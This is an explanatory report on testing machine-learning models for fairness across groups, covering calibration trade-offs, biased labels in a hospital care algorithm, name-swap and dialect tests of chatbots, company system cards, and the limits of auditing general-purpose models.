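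Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the experiment shows how the method behaves but can't confirm that its answers are right. "Explained" here also means only that other features account for the gap statistically. The features in the income model included occupation, education and working hours, and discrimination may have affected all three. A tester who controls for them can learn whether the model treats similar workers similarly, but not whether the differences between workers are fair.

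In the income data, the model was miscalibrated for the smallest group, which had 8,910 of about 950,000 people. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group badly because the group made up so little of the data.

### Samples that leave out ill people

Test data may not represent the people a model will serve. Suppose that in each of two groups, 20% of people with certain symptoms are ill, but many of the ill people never reach the hospital that collects the data. The records include 50% of the ill people in the first group, 25% of those in the second, and 80% of the healthy people in both. Among the recorded patients, 14% of the first group and 7% of the second are ill. A model that fits the records perfectly will predict those rates, although the true risk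 is 20% in both groups. If the tester uses records from the same hospital, the model will look perfectly calibrated in both groups.

Pfohl and colleagues used these sampling rates in one of their simulations, and the models were miscalibrated on the full population. Other kinds of selection do less damage. If a person's chance of being in the data depends only on their features or their group, the best model that includes group as an input remains calibrated for everyone. If that chance depends only on the outcome, the scores will be wrong but will still mean the same thing in each group. The problems are serious when it depends on the outcome together with the group or the features, because then neither a breakdown by group nor a conditional independence test is reliable. The tester can't tell which kind of selection took place without finding out how the hospital collected the data.

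### A model that predicted the wrong thing

Test data can also be complete but record the wrong outcome. The best-known case is the software mentioned earlier that selected patients for a programme of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large US teaching hospital. The programme automatically considered enrolling patients with scores in the top 3% and referred those in the top 45% to their doctors, who could recommend them.

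The software was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted their medical costs over the next year. It didn't use race, and as a predictor of cost it was close to fair. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A tester who checked its calibration by race would have found little wrong.

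Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records as well as costs, so they could compare the scores with patients' health. At the score needed for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Laboratory and clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses could be too low for people who see doctors less often.

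This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty reaching care, less trust in doctors and discrimination. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients, and making its cost predictions more accurate won't help. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

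To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict something different. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
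| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found patients with high costs and many illnesses, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the share of those patients who were Black nearly doubled from the first model to the third.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked patients at random from each score level. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

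The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as white patients by 84%. The new version used the same training method and still excluded race.

The usual advice to collect more data from a neglected group can also fail when labels are wrong. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that a shortage of people from a disadvantaged group in the training data had no clear effect on fairness when the labels were right, but that even a small share of biased labels could widen the gap in true positive rates. With fairly weak label bias, it was sometimes better to leave the group out of the training data. Extra records with the same biased labels may therefore make a model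 worse for the people they describe, though having too few records may still do harm in other cases.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

As the hospital example showed, equal error rates lead to unequal precision when an illness is more common in one group, even with a perfect sample and correct labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a similar conflict affects risk scores. They consider three conditions:

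- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The last two are versions of equal error rates for models that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

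A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals *p*, the share of the group that is ill. Let *x* be the average score of ill people and *y* that of healthy people. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which can be rearranged as

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is a model that gives every ill person a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0, because then *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and the division is impossible.

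Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly the same rate of illness. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges and doctors as well as to software.

The theorem helps to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. The company that made the tool replied that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest, whatever their race. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* traces two rival criteria of fairness to this exchange.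 Both sides could be right about the numbers, because when rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score that is calibrated in each group must average higher for one group than the other among people who are rearrested, among people who aren't, or among both.

But a score that is calibrated on rearrests may not be calibrated on crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, its members are more likely than other people to be arrested for the same behaviour. The company's defence then has the same weakness as the health software's calibration on costs.

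### Gaps as evidence

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden goes further than the theorem and argues that none of eleven statistical criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his argument, each person receives a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and the model predicts heads if that chance is above 50%. These predictions seem perfectly fair, but they can violate most of the criteria.

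Suppose half the coins in one group land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, while in a second group the figures are 60% and 40%. Heads are equally common in both groups, but a model that predicts each coin's more likely side is right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. Equal outcome rates therefore make it possible to satisfy all the criteria, but don't ensure it.

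Hedden allows that violating a criterion may still be some evidence of unfairness. Fleisher makes this the main point and argues that whether a gap counts as evidence depends on the task and on what people already know about it. This fits the causal cases well. A lower true positive rate for one group is weak evidence of unfairness if that group has more borderline patients, but much stronger evidence if the tester has reason to think that ill people look alike in both groups.

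Recent medical research shows how hard this can be to apply. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups on which a model that detects enlarged hearts did unusually well or badly. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, but the share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%, which could explain part of the difference. Sensitivity, which doesn't depend directly on how common a condition is, also differed significantly in 6 of the 17 groups. In one group the model detected 98.4% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 1.7% of healthy patients. Whatever the cause, doctors can learn almost nothing from a result that is positive for nearly everyone. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) introduces a search method called an "unfairness tree", but advises readers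 to treat its findings as differences in performance, which may or may not be unfair.

### The people who bear the errors

Patients whose illness the model misses are no better off when the gap between groups has an innocent explanation. In the first example, the best possible model misses 50 ill people in group A and 200 in group B. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that worse performance for disadvantaged groups is a moral problem in itself, separate from the decisions people make with the model. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for such groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones.

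Lazar and Stone accept that a purely statistical cause makes a gap less objectionable. They think Hedden's coins involve no injustice, since nothing is at stake and neither group is disadvantaged. But if the same group kept losing rounds that carried real benefits and burdens, the arrangement would begin to seem unfair. A gap is worse if it arises from past injustice, or if a powerful organisation such as a government endorses the model.

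The public may not want equal error rates across groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), participants who saw that a model performed differently for different groups tended to prefer options that kept those differences. But the people affected by the extra errors may disagree.

The strongest reason to keep investigating is that "best possible" means best with the information the model has, and people choose that information. Suppose a new blood test could split group B's moderate patients into two halves, one with no risk and one with an 80% risk. The model would then identify all 600 ill people in the group, and its accuracy there would rise from 70% to 85%, the same as in group A. It would also flag 50 more healthy people. The gap was unavoidable for a model given only symptoms, but the hospital could have avoided most of the harm by paying for the test.

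## Testing a language model group by group

A tester who wants to break down a chatbot's errors by group usually lacks a group label for each person and a right answer for each case, both of which the studies of faces and hospital patients had. Few people mention their race or age when they ask a chatbot to draft an email, and many different emails would meet the request.

The tester also has to choose whose group to use when breaking down the results. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lakisha, who uses a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily. Lakisha is the user, and Emily is the person written about. If the employer then asked a model to rank the applicants, Emily would also be one of the people being judged. A model can be fair to people in one of these roles and unfair to people in another. Fairness research has mostly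 dealt with people being judged, such as loan applicants and defendants, but people may well use chatbots more often to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

When group labels are missing, researchers usually use a counterfactual test, which runs the same input twice and changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name. They don't need to know anyone's group because they assign it themselves. The lack of a right answer is harder to deal with. Researchers can go back to multiple-choice questions, count refusals, compare each response with a reference text, or use a judge model (a language model that grades another model's outputs), whose grades may not match people's.

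### Swapping the user's name

Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, ran the first large test of this kind on real chats. Their models are now old, but OpenAI still uses the method. They started from messages that paying ChatGPT users had sent in late 2023 and early January 2024, and kept only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next. The test then had four steps:

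1. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers drew up a list of 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as employment, education and travel.
2. GPT-4o sorted another 11.4 million prompts into these tasks, and the researchers kept about 1.1 million.
3. The models under test answered the prompts as if they knew the user's name, with two randomly chosen names for each group.
4. GPT-4o read the responses in pairs. For gender, it judged whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither.

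The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o which group had received which response. When they did, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the groups.

A pair of responses can also look like a stereotype by accident. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model chooses each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of all pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

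net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

With no real bias, the result is 25% − 25% = 0. If the model chose education for 60% of women and 40% of men, the result would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 20%, which is the gap between the two groups. A small change in wording can remove such a gap. In the real example, the responses differed between two names until the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request. A tester therefore needs a large number of prompts.

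On random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. This average combined tasks with different rates, and stereotypes were most common when users asked for a story. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2%, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was also about twice as high when the user's name was in ChatGPT's Memory as when it was in a user-written profile.

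An analysis using GPT-4o showed no significant difference between groups in the quality of GPT-4o-mini's responses, such as their accuracy or clarity. It did show differences that are hard to classify as errors. For example, users with female names got stories with female protagonists more often, which is hard to classify because some people might like it and others might not.

The results for race are less certain than those for gender. The researchers asked people to rate samples of the same kind of pairs, and the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names. A low measured rate of racial stereotypes could therefore mean that there were few, or that GPT-4o's ratings failed to identify stereotypes that people would recognize.

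The test also covered only part of what ChatGPT does. About 30% of prompts fit one of the 66 tasks, and ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that the study mainly covered English text, two genders, and four racial and ethnic groups, and that it used names common in the United States. OpenAI also announced that it had added the test to its standard evaluations.

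### Stating a profile or writing in dialect

Users can reveal their group by stating it or by the way they write, and a model may react differently to each. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the two in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, for one-sentence responses to 2,219 unfinished sentences based on Wikipedia articles, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They phrased the request in six ways. Three versions began with a profile of a male sales executive who was Black, white or Singaporean. The other three had no profile and made the request in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore.

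Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma. After adjusting for differences between prompts, Haq and Saldías estimated that Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user with a Black profile than one with a white profile. Refusals were rare when the request had no profile. They conclude that stating an identity triggers the model's safety filters and that writing in dialect bypasses them, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak".

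The detailed counts point to a different explanation. Of the 1,743 responses that the researchers counted as refusals, only 38 were refusals on policy grounds, and the white profile had the most of these (15). The other 1,705, or 97.8%, were "soft" refusals, such as asking the user for the full prompt. That is an understandable response to half a sentence. The soft refusals were distributed like this:

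| Version of the request | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Black profile | 630 | 28% |
| White and Singaporean profiles together | 848 | 19% |
| Standard English, no profile | 95 | 4% |
| African American English, no profile | 116 | 5% |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 | 1% |

Comparing the last three rows shows the effect of dialect. African American English led to slightly more soft refusals than standard English, so it did not help bypass refusals, although Singlish did reduce them. The rate differed much more between requests with a profile and requests without one. Since even the white and Singaporean profiles had a rate of about 19%, a personal introduction followed by a sentence fragment seems to have confused Gemma.

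The difference between the Black and white profiles remains, because those prompts differed by a single word. It is a quality-of-service harm like the one in speech recognition, since some users have to ask again. But the study used only one wording for each version, and another might have given a different result. The dialect requests, such as the African American English one that began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", were also not written by native speakers. The researchers refined them with the help of a language model and checked them against linguistic guides.

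Stated profiles can also affect factual accuracy. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B that the user was, for example, Muslim, unemployed, a teenager or a PhD, and then asked it questions on which people often hold false beliefs. Accuracy differed by 3.8 percentage points between the best and worst of 18 identities. Chance makes the gap between extremes larger, and the average distance from the mean was only 0.9 points. The effect also depended on the model and the test. For gpt-oss-20B on a set of difficult general-knowledge questions, the average distance was 4.5 points.

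The cause doesn't seem to be missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama's internal activity, and the classifier was right 86% to 87% of the time whichever identity the user had stated. One remedy this suggests is to remove irrelevant identity statements from the prompt before the model answers. Doing so reduced the variation between identities by 77% on average. Telling the models not to use the information was unreliable. It reduced the variation by 73% on the general-knowledge questions but increased it by 32% on a test of harmful requests.

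### Rewriting questions in dialect

A multiple-choice test avoids the need for a judge. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions of three public benchmarks in six varieties of English and left the answer options unchanged. They used a program that applies a dialect's grammar rules to standard English and can, for example, turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The benchmarks were BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google; SciQ, which consists of science exam questions; and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion.

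The researchers report a fall in accuracy of up to about 20%. This comes from a table that includes only the questions each model had answered correctly in standard English. They chose these because a model that can answer a question in standard English but not in dialect is clearly giving dialect speakers a worse service. Another table includes all the questions that the program had changed. For Singaporean English, which had the largest falls overall, the two tables give these changes in percentage points, with all changed questions first:

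| Model | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −4.8 / −16.7 | −2.6 / −3.6 | 0.0 / −21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.6 / −11.8 | −1.9 / −2.0 | −2.8 / −10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.1 / −7.7 | −1.6 / −2.6 | −2.8 / −11.2 |

Gemma's results on MMLU show why the choice of questions matters. Its accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties of English. Out of every 1,000 questions, it answered about 341 correctly in standard English, but it got about 74 of these (21.6%) wrong after they were rewritten. Since its overall accuracy didn't change, it must also have correctly answered about 74 rewritten questions that it had got wrong in standard English. The table leaves out these gains because it includes only questions Gemma answered correctly in standard English.

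Any rewording would produce a fall in that table, because it covers only questions the model had already got right, and results on those can only stay the same or get worse. A model gets some answers right by luck, particularly a weak model on a test where guessing is right a quarter of the time, and a small change in wording can make those answers wrong. Similarly, if a teacher gives a second test of equal difficulty only to the students who passed the first, some will fail it even though they have forgotten nothing.

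A paraphrase control would separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewording. The tester would reword each question in standard English, changing it about as heavily as the dialect version did, and count the correct answers the model lost. If Gemma lost 20% of its correct answers that way, dialect would explain very little of the 21.6%. Pan and colleagues didn't include such a control.

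The figures for all changed questions are a better guide, but they are also flawed because they compare accuracy on those questions with standard-English accuracy on the whole benchmark, and the two sets may not be equally difficult. This hardly matters for Singaporean English, because the program changed nearly every question. For Chicano English it changed only 6,772 of 11,672 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy appears to fall by 6.1 points, more than the 4.8 points in the table that counts only losses. A drop that large would be impossible if both accuracies were measured on the same questions, so the changed questions must have been harder even in standard English.

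The nearly complete rewrite into Singaporean English therefore gives the most reliable estimate, a fall of about 2 to 6 points in most cases. That can still matter to users. For example, GPT-4o-mini's error rate on BoolQ rose from 12.3% to 15.4%, about a quarter more errors. Without a paraphrase control, however, we can't tell how much of the effect is due to dialect and how much to awkward computer-generated sentences.

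Pan and colleagues also looked for the grammar rules responsible. Three had large effects: using "it" where standard English has "there", dropping "is" or "are" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the total fall. Models may handle these constructions badly, in which case developers could train models on them. But this analysis also included only correctly answered questions, so the effects could partly reflect answers that any small edit would have changed.

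The true effect could also be larger than these figures. Pan and colleagues cite other research in which models did worse on African American English written by people than on the program's version. They warn that newer and larger models may behave differently from the three they tested.

### Grading fluency

People who write English as a second language are another large group that a name swap can't represent. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built a dataset called FABLE to test which features of these people's writing affect a model's response. They took real writing requests in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English at different levels of proficiency. A second model rated the English from 1 to 4 on five dimensions that language teachers use: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. After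 quality checks, 190,911 versions remained. The researchers gave 34 open models the same random sample of 5,000 versions, and a judge model scored the responses from 1 to 5.

The judge also received a good translation of the original request, so it could compare each response with what the user had wanted. Its scores correlated at 0.55 with those of two human raters, so the results are usable as averages but not to judge single responses.

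More fluent prompts generally led to better responses. A one-level increase in a dimension went with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality on a five-point scale. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the lowest to the highest level on one dimension would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. That is modest, but it could match or exceed the gain of about 0.21 points from making a model ten times as large.

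The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their responses, but they tended to match the user's organisation and vocabulary. Someone who asked for help because of limited English could therefore get a correct but poorly organised text. Of the five dimensions, content and mechanics had the strongest links with response quality. In another comparison, of prompts with similar meanings, better organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses.

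A prompt with a low content score has undeveloped ideas, so it would probably get a worse response in any language. Zhou and colleagues partly answer this objection. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the original meaning, and the instructed fluency level was only weakly related to how well the meaning survived. But a language model wrote all the imperfect English, and real learners may make different mistakes. The study also looked only at the first response. Users can often get a better one by explaining what they meant, but this takes time that fluent writers don't have to spend.

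### Comparing languages

The biggest differences may be between languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research showing that models perform much worse in languages with little text online, including Amharic and Sepedi. One reason is the tokenizer, the component that divides text into the units a model reads. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to keep common English words whole but break words in other languages into many fragments, which makes patterns in those languages harder to learn.

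Models are less accurate in such languages, and Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that they are also more likely to produce harmful content and less likely to follow instructions. Many people type Indian languages in the Latin alphabet, and models do worse on these messages than on the same languages in their own scripts, even when they appear to interpret the request correctly.

Averages across languages look much better. A comment in a Hacker News thread on the *System Card* for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, lists scores of 93.2%, 92.9% and 90.5% on three multilingual tests. These averages have the same weakness as the hospital software's 95%. On a test with equal numbers of questions in 40 languages, a model could average 93.2% by scoring 95% in 38 languages and only 59% in the other two.

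A low score in a single language can reflect problems with the test as well as the model. A translated question may contain mistakes, or ask about American law or history that speakers of the language have little reason to know. Using exam questions originally written in each language avoids bad translations, but the scores are no longer directly comparable because the questions differ.

### Whether a name or profile stands in for a real user

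All the counterfactual tests described here measure how a model's responses change when only a sign of group membership changes. They don't measure how well the model serves each group. For example, a chatbot might fail on 5% of requests in standard English and 8% of requests in a certain dialect, whatever the user's name. If 60% of one group's requests are in the dialect, the chatbot will fail that group 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 5% = 6.8% of the time, compared with 5% for a group that writes only in standard English. A name-swap test would find no gap, because it sends the same messages under both groups' names.

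A test can also exaggerate a problem. If a name causes a gap of 2 percentage points, but the chatbot has the name in only 15% of chats, the gap across all chats is 0.3 points. Stated profiles may be even rarer, since hardly anyone begins a request with "I'm a Black male". Haq and Saldías reply that chatbots with a memory feature can store such facts, so a single mention could affect a user's later conversations for a long time. Only the companies running the chatbots can easily measure how often this happens.

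Different signs of the same group can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model serves that group badly. In Haq and Saldías's study, responses to the Singaporean profile were slightly less similar to the original Wikipedia text than responses to the white profile, while responses to Singlish were the most similar of all. A single name can also suggest gender, race, religion and age at once, so a gap between responses to two names may have little to do with the attribute the tester meant to change.

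Counterfactual tests remain the best way to show that a model is reacting to group membership itself, since nothing else differs between the two inputs. They are suited to checking whether a model treats like cases alike. To find out which people get bad answers, a tester needs real requests from people whose groups are known. This raises the same problems of consent, privacy and missing labels that the workshop teams described earlier had struggled with.

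### What companies tested before 2025

Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten sets of tests that companies had published for their own models: one from OpenAI, two each from Google and Meta, and five from Anthropic. They found 23 evaluations of social bias or discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks, and sorted them into six types:

| Type of evaluation | Companies |
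|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic |
| Avoiding toxic text | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes | Google, Meta, Anthropic |
| Writing about people from particular groups | Google, Meta |
| Translating gendered pronouns | Google |
| Making decisions about imaginary people | Anthropic |

Google used the widest range, though the models, PaLM 2 and early versions of Gemini, are now old. For PaLM 2, it checked whether the model gave people the wrong gender when translating from 26 languages into English and from English into 13 others.

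The reviewers mainly object that 17 of the 23 evaluations "see red", meaning that they assume a hostile user, try to provoke a biased response or start from an openly harmful situation such as hate speech. Most people use chatbots for ordinary purposes and can encounter bias without trying to provoke it. One multiple-choice question, for example, describes two pupils, Nancy and Donald, and asks which of them is bad at maths. A model passes if it answers that nobody can tell. But when other researchers asked for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, a model wrote about John, the star of the Spanish class, and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico.

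The figure of 17 depends on a broad definition, since nearly any bias test tries to provoke a biased response. The example is more persuasive than the count because it shows that a model can pass a test about stereotypes and still produce them in everyday writing. The evaluations in the table concern people a model writes about or makes decisions about, or users with bad intentions. Whichever definition is used, none of the six types compares the service that different groups of ordinary users receive. First-Person Fairness, which the review doesn't cover, was designed to make that comparison.

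### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI still relies on that test. First-Person Fairness is the only bias evaluation listed in the contents of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. The bias section takes up a page at most, since the next section begins on the same page. That next section, on the most dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, runs to more than 45 pages.

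OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes separate results for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. These tests check whether the model follows stricter rules for teenagers, so they don't show whether it answers teenagers as accurately as it answers adults. The card's safety overview mentions no other demographic group. For health questions, the card gives a single score for each version of the test (64.7 on the version for clinicians), with no breakdown by the patient's age, sex or ethnicity.

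Anthropic includes "bias and integrity" among its standard evaluations. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the results as broadly comparable to the previous model's. The specific findings given there are about elections and even-handedness on political topics. These are also forms of bias, but they concern opinions, not how well the model works for different groups. Cards also go out of date quickly. By November Anthropic had published another, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

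OpenAI's name test, as the company described it in 2024, leaves out groups including non-binary people, Indigenous people, older people, disabled people, religious minorities, and people who write in a dialect, a second language or a language other than English. Names can't represent most of these groups, but Eloundou and colleagues point out that the profile ChatGPT users can write about themselves could state a religion, an age or a disability. They also published the instructions that outsiders need to run such tests. A stated profile is an imperfect substitute for a real user, but it would let OpenAI extend its test to some of these groups.

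## The argument that no audit can cover a general-purpose model

Several researchers argue that nobody can audit a general-purpose model for all the people and uses it serves. They accept that a test can find a gap in one task, as the name swaps and dialect questions did, but they reject any verdict on the model as a whole. If they are right, no number of tests could justify a provider's claim that its chatbot works acceptably for every group.

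### The argument step by step

No single source contains the whole argument. Put together, four of them support these steps:

1. An audit tests a system against a standard, and a standard needs a defined use and a defined set of people.
2. The makers of a general-purpose model don't define its uses or its users, and new ones keep appearing.
3. A good result for one group in one use doesn't establish a good result for another group or another use.
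4. There are too many combinations of groups and uses to test one by one.
5. Therefore no audit can establish that the model works acceptably for everyone it serves.

The demand for a defined use comes from a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, co-author of Gender Shades, and Émile Torres. They criticise companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, an imagined system more intelligent than any so far. Their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, says that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles but can't properly test undefined ones for safety. An engineer can test a lift, for example, because a plate on the wall gives its maximum load. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, quotes the view that "one cannot design appropriate tests" to find out what such systems should be used for. *Stop treating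 ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) also argues that it is hard to test a product under "standard operating conditions" if its maker advertises it for any environment. Today's chatbots are less open-ended, since their makers forbid some uses, but nobody has listed all the permitted ones.

Mitchell explains why even the makers have no list. Developers collect as much training data as they can, and the data happen to contain examples of many different tasks. The grid of people and contexts described earlier, a chart in Mitchell's Senate testimony, shows what a list would have to include. For a chatbot meant to help office workers write letters, the eight boxes might begin like this (the entries are invented):

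| Context | Intended users | Unintended users | Intended people affected | Unintended people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: writing letters | An office worker | A child writing to a school | The person who gets the letter | A colleague whom the letter criticises |
| Unintended: judging people | A manager ranking job applicants | A landlord choosing tenants | The applicants | The tenants |

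Another row covers out-of-scope uses, for which the system won't work. Mitchell says results in unintended contexts are unpredictable because nobody developed the system for them. Mitchell recommends the chart as a practical exercise for developers and auditors of high-impact AI, and doesn't call it impossible to complete. The testimony supports the argument only if we add that nobody can know when the row for unintended contexts is complete.

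*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) gives the reason for doubting that good results carry over. It compares general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to show everything in the world. The museum's rooms cover arbitrary categories, such as carrots, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. GLUE, then a leading test of "general language understanding", had eight or nine tasks, all in English, which its makers chose from 30 proposals by colleagues, largely on practical grounds such as licensing. In ImageNet, the best-known test of object recognition, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

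Both benchmarks are now old, and newer collections are much larger. Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), describes sets of hundreds of tasks that researchers built because they couldn't test every real use. But Raji and colleagues object mainly to how tasks are chosen. If the tasks weren't chosen to represent real use, adding more of the same kind won't make them representative, so the answer "is not to add more rooms". They recommend keeping benchmarks for well-defined tasks and studying a model's broader behaviour with other methods, including audits and disaggregated analysis. They therefore argue against general scores, and only indirectly against general audits.

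The claim about the number of combinations comes from Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025), who give the fullest version of the argument in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. They write that testing fairness in a single context already takes a lot of work, and that the work multiplies with every new population, use and sensitive attribute. They call the difficulty inherent, meaning it would remain even if researchers had much better ways to measure bias. Despite the title, they offer no formal proof. They say that the outcome of a mathematical analysis would depend on its assumptions, and that new definitions of fairness might get around the problem.

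The argument mixes three separate claims: there are too many combinations to test, the model has no defined target population, and no single model could be fair in every context. More money would pay for more tests, but it wouldn't tell an auditor whose failures to count. The first two claims are about what an auditor can find out, while the third is about the limits of the model itself.

### Counting the combinations

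Suppose an auditor wants to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001, the probability of seeing no failures falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

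Now take the 180 groups from the earlier example, which combined sex, ethnicity, age and insurance, and the 66 tasks in OpenAI's name test. Call each pairing of a group with a task a cell. There are 180 × 66 = 11,880 cells, so the auditor needs nearly 36 million cases. The number depends heavily on how rare a failure the auditor wants to rule out:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases per cell | Cases for all 11,880 cells |
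|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 29 | 345,000 |
| Above 1 in 100 | 299 | 3.6 million |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 36 million |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 356 million |

A limit of 1 in 100 may be strict enough for party invitations but not for questions about drug doses.

These figures are too low. OpenAI's 66 tasks covered only about 30% of the prompts in its study. If the rest divide into tasks of similar size, there are about 220 tasks, and the 36 million cases become 119 million. The table also allows a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion in each cell, so if the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 everywhere, about 600 cells would still show no errors. To be 95% confident about all 11,880 cells, the auditor needs about 12,400 error-free cases in each, or 147 million in total for the original 66 tasks alone.

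A good model can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 cases. About 3,100 of the 11,880 cells would then fail the test. The auditor could allow one failure in each cell, but would then need about 4,700 cases per cell instead of 3,000.

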